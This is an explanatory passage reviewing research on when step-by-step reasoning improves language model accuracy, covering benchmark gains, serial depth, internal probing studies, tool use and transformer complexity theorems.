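Because MMLU covers many subjects, researchers can use it to see which questions within a single exam gain from step-by-step reasoning. The average gain over the 14 models was 3.2 points on MMLU and 10.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Mathematics gained most, with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, going from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics. Business questions in MMLU-Pro also gained a lot, and when Sprague and colleagues read them, they found that many involved calculations about money. Subject labels were therefore too crude, so the researchers looked for a feature of individual questions. They trained a simple classifier on the words and symbols in the questions and the models' reasoning, which led them to the equals sign. The presence of "=" alone was as good as the whole classifier at predicting where the steps would help.

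They then divided the questions into those with an equals sign, either in the question or in the model's reply, and those without. The paper reports that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from the questions with one. This figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 70B, whose gain breaks down as follows:

> total gain = 1.8 points (questions with "=") + 0.1 points (all other questions) = 1.9 points

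Questions with an equals sign account for about 95% of the total gain, although they make up only 10.6% of the questions. Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives a gain of about 17 points (1.8 / 0.106) on questions with an equals sign and about 0.1 points (0.1 / 0.894) on the rest.

For most models, the split was less extreme. The equals-sign questions produced 10% of the gain for Llama 2 7B and all of it for Qwen 2 7B, which got slightly worse on the other questions. Averaged over the 14 models, the picture is this:

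| Exam | Questions with "=" | Their share of the gain | Gain on questions with "=" | Gain on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10% | 57% | about 21 points | just under 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 42% | 89% | about 25 points | about 2 points |

So the 95% figure overstates mathematics' share of the gain on MMLU, but questions with an equals sign did gain roughly ten times as much as questions without one.

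The test has limited practical use because the equals sign may appear only in the model's reasoning, which the model hasn't written yet when someone is deciding whether to ask for a chain of thought. Among the questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted which would gain.

### Questions with several steps but no calculation

Step-by-step reasoning improved performance fairly consistently on two datasets outside mathematics and formal logic, StrategyQA and MuSR. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets of commonsense, knowledge and informal reasoning, for a total of 182 comparisons. Some of these would look significant by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.05 / 182, or about 0.00027. Gains met this threshold in 59 comparisons, 26 of them on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The gain was significant for 10 models on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR.

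A gain on StrategyQA is unsurprising given how its questions were built, but the stronger models benefited less. Three models scored above 80% with direct answers. Step-by-step reasoning changed their accuracy by +1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B), −2.3 points (GPT-4o mini) and −1.0 points (GPT-4o), while the other eleven models gained 5.7 points on average. This may be because the strong models could already connect two or three familiar facts without writing them down.

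MuSR consists of long stories with a hidden logical structure. In its murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect with a motive, a means and an opportunity, so the model has to check the text for all three for each suspect. On these mysteries, the models other than Llama 2 7B averaged 61.9% with direct answers and 72.3% with a chain of thought, a gain of 10.4 points. GPT-4o and Qwen 2 72B each gained more than 16 points. The gain was 8.5 points on the MuSR questions about where objects are.

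Reasoning lowered scores by 2.6 points on the third part of MuSR, which is about assigning people to jobs, but the effect depended on the prompt. Nine of the models also answered these questions after seeing a worked example. Reasoning lowered their scores by an average of 5.1 points without the example but raised them by 10.0 with it. With an example in both conditions, reasoning raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 54.4% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the final step, working out the best assignment, is hard to explain in an instruction and easier to see in an example. This was the only dataset where examples changed whether reasoning helped, but it shows that reasoning can fail to help because the model reasons in the wrong way.

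Step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy on MuSiQue from 63.5% to 62.4%, even though its questions also require several steps. Sprague and colleagues illustrate the type with "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" Qwen 2 72B lost almost 13 points. The answers are short phrases, so the lack of a gain can't be due to a multiple-choice format.

The number of steps a question takes therefore doesn't determine whether it gains from step-by-step reasoning. In a murder mystery, the model must track several findings about several suspects, while a question about penicillin requires it to look up one fact and then another. Sprague and colleagues concluded from further tests that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with carrying out and tracking operations, and less with planning them.

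### Models trained to reason at length

In all these experiments, the chain of thought came from a prompt. A built-in reasoning mode might help on questions where a prompted chain didn't.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scale or Reason?* using distillation, the training of a small "student" model on the replies of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same 1.3 million general prompts twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The researchers trained two students at each of five sizes, one on the ordinary replies and one on the replies with long reasoning. The table shows how many points higher the reasoning student scored.

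| Kind of question | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answer | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open answer | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

The last row is the closest to commonsense. It averages scores on WinoGrande, OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), and the miscellaneous questions in MMLU. The largest student scored 82.3% after training on ordinary replies and 90.4% after training on reasoning, a much bigger gain than Sprague and colleagues found on similar questions. The gain grew with the size of the student, and the smallest student got worse.

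The ordinary students probably learned Qwen3's habit of writing out steps even with its reasoning mode off, so these figures are not gains over a direct answer. The mathematics rows would then show what long reasoning adds to a short chain of thought. The study also compares two differently trained models. The reasoning students learned from much more text, because the replies they trained on were 5 to 20 times longer. Some of the 8 points may come from that training rather than from the reasoning they wrote when answering.

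A second experiment used 300,000 mathematics problems for training. The largest student still gained 8.7 points from reasoning on the general multiple-choice questions, so at that size the benefit carried over from one subject to another. The smallest lost 14.9 points. On general open-ended questions, reasoning students of every size did worse than ordinary ones, by 23.6 points at the smallest size and 1.6 at the largest.

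Boizard and colleagues conclude that the format of the answer predicts the value of reasoning, relative to the computation it uses, better than the subject does. Reasoning made replies about 7 times longer on open questions and 10 to 15 times longer on multiple-choice ones, so a similar gain took more computation on multiple choice. With the same computing budget, a larger model trained on ordinary replies usually matched or beat a smaller one trained to reason. Reasoning was competitive only on open questions, and mainly from 7 billion parameters up. Student models trained on ordinary replies first and on reasoning for the last quarter of their training got most of the gain. In accuracy alone, though, subject mattered more than format for the largest student model, which gained 21.1 and 14.7 points on the two formats of mathematics question and 8.1 on both formats of general question.

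To separate format from subject, they also compared open-ended and multiple-choice benchmarks within law, physics and programming. This evidence is limited because the paired benchmarks also differ in task. In programming, for instance, the open-ended task was to summarize code, while the multiple-choice benchmark was an exam. Sprague and colleagues, who looked only at accuracy, found that format made little difference.

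### One model with its reasoning on and off

Switching a single model's reasoning mode on and off avoids comparing two differently trained models. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this for five Qwen3 models and Claude Sonnet 4, as part of a test of 33 models on one easy and one hard set of questions.

The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, plus 133 of the simpler problems from MATH. A typical question is how many centimeters long a one-meter steel rod is. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the six models, from 89.0% to 93.8%. The others already scored 95.9% to 97.4% and gained 1.4 to 2.2 points. On the general questions alone, the four larger Qwen3 models changed by −0.1 to +0.9 points, so most of their overall gain seems to have come from the simple math problems. These models wrote about 1,400 to 1,600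 tokens of reasoning per question.

The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 kinds, including mazes, Go problems, logical deduction and counting letters, along with 60 competition mathematics problems. Here reasoning made a very large difference:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 29.2 | +22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 47.7 | +33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.0 | 52.4 | +38.4 |
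| Qwen3-32B | 14.9 | 51.0 | +36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.9 | 55.5 | +36.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1 | 58.3 | +26.2 |

With reasoning off, these models still wrote about 1,400 to 2,200 tokens per problem, so the gains show what long, trained reasoning adds to an ordinary chain of thought rather than to a direct answer. The models of 2024 gained little from writing out steps on the LSAT scheduling puzzles because they couldn't complete the steps. Models trained to reason at length have improved a lot on problems of that general kind.

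But both sets exaggerate the contrast between easy and hard questions. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a general question in the easy set only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the expected answer eight times out of eight, which left almost no room for reasoning to help. They kept a puzzle in the hard set only if Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it by a clear margin, so a large gain was almost guaranteed. The results show that both kinds of question exist, but not how common each is. CommonsenseQA, which the average model of 2024 got about 79% right, falls between the two sets.

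The study also suggests that models are poor at telling which questions need reasoning. Among the easy general questions, they wrote more for engineering than for history, but the extra reasoning had no significant relationship with the gain. Questions with numerical answers prompted longer reasoning even when they asked for a simple fact. In multiple-choice questions, each irrelevant option the researchers added made the Qwen3 models write about 42 more tokens.

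### How far the old pattern still holds

Most small and medium-sized models still need written steps for school arithmetic. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K without reasoning. The models answered 27% of the problems correctly on average, ranging from 11% to 47% for the best, Qwen3.5 27B. Telling the models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards helped on some competition problems, raising Llama 3.3 70B from 19.8% to 28.7% on a contest for middle school students, but it changed the GSM8K average by just 0.1 points. Explaining the answer afterwards had also done almost nothing for LaMDA's school arithmetic in 2022.

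The pattern is different for the largest models. Qwen4-Max gained only 6 points over the forced baseline on GSM8K but 16 on BIG-Bench Hard. School arithmetic is becoming easy enough for the strongest models to do without steps, but steps still help them on harder symbolic tasks.

The next table brings the studies together. The third column matters when comparing rows because some studies compare long reasoning with a short chain of thought, while others compare a chain of thought with a direct answer.

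| Type of task | Typical gain in points | Compared with | Models and year of study | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | +52 | Direct answer | 14 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | +6 | Forced direct answer | Qwen4-Max, 2026 | Ariel and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +28 | Direct answer | 14 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
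| Mathematics with open answers | +21 | Student trained on ordinary replies | 14B student, 2025 | Boizard and colleagues |
| Logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | +15 | Direct answer | 14 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | +16 | Forced direct answer | Qwen4-Max, 2026 | Ariel and colleagues |
| Puzzles and contest problems chosen to need reasoning | +26 to +38 | Same model, reasoning mode off | Qwen3 8B to 235B and Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Aggarwal and colleagues |
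| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | +10 | Direct answer | 13 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Connecting a few facts (StrategyQA, MuSiQue) | −1 to +4 | Direct answer | 14 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA, PIQA, SIQA) | −1 to 0 | Direct answer | 14 models, 2024 | Sprague and colleagues |
| General multiple choice, including WinoGrande | +8 | Student trained on ordinary replies | 14B student, 2025 | Boizard and colleagues |
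| Easy general questions | 0 to +1 | Same model, reasoning mode off | Qwen3 8B to 235B, 2025 | Aggarwal and colleagues |

Training models to reason at length has clearly widened the range of tasks that benefit from reasoning, which now includes puzzles and contest problems that an ordinary chain of thought could not solve. These tasks are still mostly symbolic, so the 2024 pattern has broadened without being overturned, and it has barely changed for easy factual questions.

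The benefit of reasoning is least certain for commonsense questions of medium difficulty. Results from the student models that Boizard and colleagues trained suggest that long reasoning might add several points on these questions, but part of that gain could come from the training itself. Aggarwal and colleagues isolated the effect of the reasoning mode, but only on easy questions. A much better test would be to run a current flagship model on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, first with forced direct answers and then with long reasoning.

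## Why multi-step arithmetic gains from written steps

Here is a word problem with four steps:

> A baker bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls. She throws away 18 burnt rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. She sells each bag for $3. How much money does she take in?

| Calculation | Needed from the question | Needed from the step before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls baked | 14 and 12 | nothing | 168 |
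| Rolls left | 18 | 168 | 150 |
| Bags | 6 | 150 | 25 |
| Money | 3 | 25 | 75 |

Each calculation after the first needs the previous result, so a solver must do them in order. The problem's serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another, is four. Serial depth can be smaller than the number of calculations. The ferry problem takes five calculations, but its serial depth is also four because a solver can count the cars on the full crossings and those on the half-full ones independently.

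A model that writes its steps does one calculation at a time. To get 25, it needs only the 150 it has just written and the 6 in the question. A model that answers directly has to produce "75" right after the question, usually as a single token. If it follows the same steps, its earlier layers must compute 168 in time for later layers to subtract 18, then divide, then multiply, all in one forward pass. It has to hold 168, 150 and 25 inside the network instead of writing them down.

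If the model that writes out its steps puts 158 for 14 × 12, its later results will be wrong too. But anyone can see the mistake in the text, and the 140 rolls left over don't fill a whole number of bags, so the model has a chance to notice. If the model that answers directly makes the same mistake, it gives only a wrong number. It can also fail even when its arithmetic is correct, if a result doesn't reach the layer that uses it.

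### What happens inside the model

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced single calculations through the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. On one-step problems, the choice of operation (adding or subtracting, for instance) appeared around layers 13 and 14. At layers 15 and 16, the two numbers reached the position where the model gives its answer, and at layer 18 the model began to calculate the result. To check this, the researchers copied the internal state from a subtraction problem written with letters into an addition problem with numbers, and the model then subtracted the numbers. One calculation therefore used more than half of the model's layers, and Llama 3 8B solved only 16.5% of simple problems that combined two additions or subtractions.

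Language models that write out their steps seem to calculate each result shortly before writing it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the values of A and B from each model's internal state at each point in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Once the chain reached the relevant step, the probes were right at least 97% of the time.

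Probes can mislead, however. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed that every token in a question leaves a trace in the model's later states, so a probe that seems to detect a calculated value may be detecting the numbers used to calculate it. Merin therefore took problems of the same kind that a model had answered correctly without steps, and replaced the model's entire internal state with the state from another problem. The replacement was made between the equation for the intermediate value and the token before the answer. If the model were carrying the intermediate value forward, its answer should have changed to match the new value. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original numbers. So the model apparently didn't carry the intermediate value forward, even when it got the answer right. The test can't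 rule out that the model carried a weak version of the final answer.

Models use the intermediate results they write down in later steps. In the experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), randomly changing values in the chain changed the later steps and the final answer accordingly. The exceptions were easy subproblems, where the model had learned a shortcut and didn't use the written value. Models also kept most of their ability when the chain contained only the intermediate results.

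*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on tasks that combine many steps, such as working out whether a count is odd or even, a model's internal signal for the final answer is close to random early in the chain of thought. On questions about knowledge or meaning, the signal appears much earlier.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves deciding which calculations to do (planning) and doing them (execution). A chain of thought contains both, so its benefit could come from either. Sprague and colleagues separated the two by having models write a plan first. For arithmetic, the plan was a short Python program. For the baker's problem, it might look like this:

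```
rolls = 14 * 12
unburnt = rolls - 18
bags = unburnt / 6
money = bags * 3
```

The program lists every step but doesn't include the results. After writing it, the model either answered immediately or worked through the program in writing. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. For logic problems, the plan was a list of statements in formal logic, and Z3, an automated theorem prover, took the place of the Python interpreter.

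The researchers ran this on GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard (which has larger numbers) and two logic datasets, FOLIO and ContextHub. One part of ContextHub tests deduction (working out what follows from some facts and rules), and the other tests abduction (working out what would explain a given outcome). The table shows accuracy averaged over four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini), calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

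| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written solution | Ordinary chain of thought | Plan, then tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 60.1 |
| ContextHub, deduction | 44.1 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 83.9 |
| ContextHub, abduction | 44.0 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 69.7 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 58.9 |

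On GSM8K, writing a plan raised accuracy by less than 2 points, and working through the plan in writing raised it by another 50 points. The plans were mostly good, since running them in Python gave the right answer 81% of the time. When the models had to answer immediately from the plans, they were right only 28% of the time. Even Llama 3.1 70B, whose programs worked 94.4% of the time, scored only 42.2% this way.

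The logic results are less clear. On ContextHub's deduction tasks, a plan alone recovered half of the gain from a chain of thought, and on its abduction tasks a plan recovered all of it. Much of this recovery comes from two small models whose scores when answering directly were suspiciously low (23.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on deduction and 21.7% for Mistral 7B on abduction), so the plan may have helped them with something other than logic. On FOLIO, no method changed the average score by more than a few points.

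Cheng and colleagues divided GSM8K differently and got a similar result for arithmetic. They tested four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on the original problems and on three partial tasks. In one, the model received the finished expression, such as (14 × 12 − 18) / 6 × 3, and only had to calculate it. In the other two, it only had to write the expression, using either the numbers or letters in their place. The average gains from a chain of thought were:

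- 62.8 points on the original problems
- 58.7 points on calculating the expression
- 17.6 points on writing the expression with numbers
- 6.7 points on writing it with letters

The two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gained only about 1 point from a chain of thought when writing the expression with letters. They had room to improve, since the larger one got 76.8% of these right without it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because an expression is longer than a number, and a model that writes one directly is already writing out part of its work. This may hide some of the benefit for planning.

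On SVAMP, a set of one-step word problems, even models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated well without a chain of thought. They were often better at calculating than at setting up the expression. The difficulty on GSM8K comes from doing several calculations in a row.

### A direct test of serial depth

If the difficulty comes from the number of steps, accuracy should fall as problems get longer when models answer directly, but not when they write out the steps. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* on three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and ARC-Challenge) and all 164 Python programming tasks in a fifth, HumanEval.

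For the direct condition, Kurtulush asked for the answer alone and limited the reply to 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, 64 on MATH, and 256 on HumanEval, since a program needs more room. The limit with a chain of thought was 2,048 tokens. This baseline is stricter than only asking for a direct answer, but less strict than starting the answer for the model.

Kurtulush predicted that written steps would help on GSM8K and MATH and would make no difference or do harm on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush registered these predictions publicly in May 2026, before most of the results were in, but disclosed that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU was already known. The table gives accuracy with direct answers, accuracy with a chain of thought, and the gain, which Kurtulush calculated before rounding.

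| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

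Written steps produced very large gains on GSM8K and MATH. They did no harm on MMLU and ARC, but the only statistically significant gain there was Qwen2.5-7B's on MMLU.

The large losses on MMLU and ARC reported in an early draft came from an error in the scoring program, which took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in a reply as the answer. A chain of thought that goes through the options begins with A, so the program often recorded A whatever the model concluded. When Kurtulush corrected this, the losses disappeared.

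HumanEval doesn't fit the pattern, but it is a poor test of direct answers. With 256 tokens, the model can write a whole function, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first. Kurtulush has no explanation for Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 28.7 points. The loss needs an independent check, partly because an error in an earlier version of the HumanEval scoring put Qwen2.5-32B's direct score at 15.9% instead of 62.2%.

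The more informative test divides the problems within one benchmark by length. For GSM8K, Kurtulush counted the calculations in each reference solution. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Calculations in the solution | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

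Direct accuracy falls by two-thirds between the second group and the third, and both groups are large enough for the drop to be reliable. The last group has only 14 problems, so its exact percentages mean little. The model got one right when answering directly and 13 with a chain of thought.

The model did no better on one-step problems than on those with two or three steps, which is odd. The labels may be wrong. *RetroThinker* (2026), which sorted GSM8K problems by the same kind of count, left out the one-step group because it found those labels unreliable. A reference solution can also put several operations on one line.

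The trend is less steep on MATH. As the number of equations rose from one to seven or more, Qwen2.5-32B's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, while its accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 88.3% to 82.7%. The number of equations is a cruder measure there because one line of competition mathematics can be much harder than another.

Kurtulush describes accuracy with written steps as roughly independent of depth. The small decline on GSM8K is about what a low error rate per step would produce. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it solves a k-step problem with probability p to the power k. With p at 98.5%, it would solve 93% of five-step problems and 90% of seven-step problems.

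Accuracy therefore stays nearly flat as the number of steps grows only if the model rarely makes a mistake on a single step. *RetroThinker* reports a steep decline for models that listen to spoken questions and reason before replying. The baseline model solved 23.1% of the three-step GSM8K problems and 12.8% of the four-step ones, and an improved version solved 37.9% and 25.2%. Both solved almost none of the problems with six or more steps.

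### Could the models have memorized the answers?

If the models had memorized whole GSM8K solutions during training, and not just the final answers, their chain-of-thought scores would be too high and the measured gain too large. Kurtulush checked for this by repeating the experiment on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers.

| Model | Direct answer, GSM8K → GSM-Symbolic | Chain of thought, GSM8K → GSM-Symbolic | Gain, GSM8K → GSM-Symbolic |
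|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1 → 19.2 | 91.1 → 84.6 | 68.0 → 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 → 14.1 | 73.6 → 79.5 | 59.9 → 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9 → 30.4 | 93.8 → 90.1 | 53.9 → 59.8 |

The gain stayed at around 60 points or more for every model, so memorized solutions can't account for much of it. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-32B, whose score fell 9.5 points when it answered directly. The model may have memorized some GSM8K answers, or the new numbers may be harder. If it did memorize answers, written steps helped it slightly more than the original result suggests.

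This check doesn't cover MMLU or ARC. Direct accuracy on ARC was already between 82% and 95%, which left little room for a gain, and Kurtulush accepts that the models may have seen these questions in training. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence that the questions need only shallow computation.

### What the depth results can't settle

Kurtulush's three models are small by current standards, and larger ones can do more in a single pass. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B correctly solved more than half of a set of five-step addition and subtraction problems without writing any steps, while models of around 7 billion parameters could hardly solve multi-step problems. The number of steps at which direct answers fail will therefore differ between models.

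The depth labels are also rough. Counting the calculations in a solution overstates the serial depth of problems like the ferry one, where some calculations don't depend on each other. On MMLU and ARC, Kurtulush found no way to measure depth and assigned every question a depth of one. The study's correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain, across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, adds little evidence because each benchmark received one of only two depth values. A second model classified the type of computation behind 200 questions from each large benchmark and all of HumanEval. Its labels matched Kurtulush's on 96% of the GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of those from ARC.

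Kurtulush also uses labels from the theory of computation, calling GSM8K and MATH "P-complete" and MMLU and ARC "TC0". Computer scientists believe P-complete problems can't be sped up much by doing many parts at once. A network with a fixed number of layers can solve TC0 problems however long the input gets. These classes describe how difficulty increases as inputs grow without limit, but a GSM8K problem has at most about eight steps. The theorem on transformer depth that inspired the study has the same drawback, as Kurtulush acknowledges, because it applies only to prompts far longer than any computer could store.

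A problem's complexity class can even be misleading about whether a model needs written steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that adding up a list of numbers is a TC0 problem, so in principle a model could learn to add a long list in one forward pass. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common words to numbers between −99 and 99, then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. Because the instructions contained the whole plan, the task tested only execution. Without written steps, none of four large models, the biggest with about a trillion parameters, could add more than six numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. With built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

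Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately, one item per turn over a long conversation. Models were almost perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total. Answering the baker's problem directly also requires keeping a running total, but within a single pass.

### Recorded results or extra computation

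A chain of thought gives a model somewhere to record results and many more forward passes. Kurtulush's design can't separate the effects of these two, because the model got both in one condition and neither in the other. Other experiments can at least partly separate them.

In Sprague and colleagues' test, a model that wrote a program before answering gained less than 2 points on GSM8K. The program gave the model dozens of extra forward passes and a complete list of steps, but not the results of those steps. In 2022, LaMDA had gained nothing from writing a row of dots, which also added tokens without results.

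Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer directly many times, until it had used as many tokens as a chain of thought would, and then took the most common answer. This helped only slightly, and the model still did far better with a chain of thought. Total computation was similar, but no attempt could build on the results of another. For long calculations, extra computation seems to help mainly when the model can write a result down and use it in the next step.

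### Letting a program do the calculating

If the benefit lies mostly in execution, a model could write the plan and leave the calculations to a computer. Sprague and colleagues tested five methods, and this one did best in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The advantage was clearest on GSM8K-Hard, where every model scored 18 to 26 points higher with the tool than with a chain of thought. Multiplying large numbers in writing is slow and error-prone for a language model but trivial for Python. On ordinary GSM8K, the numbers are small enough for written arithmetic, and three of the four models scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with a chain of thought. Only Mistral 7B, the weakest model, did better with the tool.

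The tool's average accuracy also fell from 81% on GSM8K to 60% on GSM8K-Hard. Python doesn't make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the models must have written worse programs or the harder dataset must contain some bad questions or answers. For example, a problem about a family can stop making sense when the family has four million children.

A tool also helps only if the model can write input that the tool accepts. On GSM8K, at most 8.6% of any model's programs failed to run. On FOLIO, whose sentences are harder to translate into formal logic, Z3 rejected between 17% and 47% of the plans, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random guess. These failures explain why the tool did worse than a chain of thought on FOLIO. FOLIO has three possible answers, so about a third of the guesses should have been right. On that assumption, Llama 3.1 70B got roughly 77% of the problems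 right when its plan ran, compared with 72.4% for a chain of thought on the whole set. However, the problems it could translate may have been easier.

A model that uses a tool still has to write something before the answer, because the program is itself written reasoning, but it doesn't have to write the results. This works only when the model can state the whole problem precisely. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program, so the model has to carry out some of the steps itself. One example is choosing where to hang a wet coat, which also gives a chain of thought little to calculate.

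## How much a model can work out before it writes anything

When models answer GSM8K problems without writing out steps, their accuracy falls as the number of calculations rises, but they still get some two- and three-step problems right. A single forward pass can therefore do some steps in sequence, and the number of layers limits how many.

At each token, a layer can use only what the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones. So if layer 20 works out that the baker has 150 rolls left, only layers 21 and above can divide that number by 6.

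Once the model has written "150", even the first layer can use it in the next forward pass. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, a late layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing out a result as resetting its depth to zero.

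### What the theorems prove

Theorists study the limit by fixing the number of layers and letting the input grow indefinitely. They compare the model to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each read some bits and output one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can read any number of bits.

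Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0 because a circuit can combine many of them at the same time. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles probably isn't in TC0, but a short series can still be easy.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it can write before answering.

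| Tokens written first, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, with no known concrete reasoning problem that benefits |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of n |

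These results describe idealized models, whose internal numbers need slightly more precision as the text gets longer. The proofs of what a transformer can do also assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer reads earlier tokens, and a small change to how the model rescales its internal numbers. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The claim that a model can't track the cups without writing depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain that problem.

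Li and colleagues assumed fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, their transformers can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates. AC0 circuits can't even compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates, because it can write one gate's output per token and look up earlier outputs.

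The researchers also trained small transformers on such tasks. On shuffles of five objects, models that didn't write steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while models that did write them did well. Training with steps also gives a model more to learn from. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained other models to predict every intermediate result without feeding those results back in. On all three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, these models did worse than models that could read their own steps.

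In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit without relying on an unproven conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each using the previous result and one new piece of information from the question. A transformer with L layers can't do this on long enough inputs unless it is very wide, meaning that it handles a lot of information at each token. A narrow model can do it with L + 1 layers, or with one layer if it writes out L steps.

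### Why the theorems don't predict a GSM8K score

The limit that Chen and colleagues proved applies only when

> attention heads × numbers per head × bits per number ≤ n^(1 / 2^(4L))

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens and L the number of layers. In Llama 3 8B, the left-hand side is 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536, or 2^16. If the model had just one layer, the prompt would need at least 2^256 tokens, or about 10^77, for the theorem to apply. For its actual 32 layers, the required number of tokens has more than 10^39 digits. A GSM8K problem has perhaps a hundred tokens.

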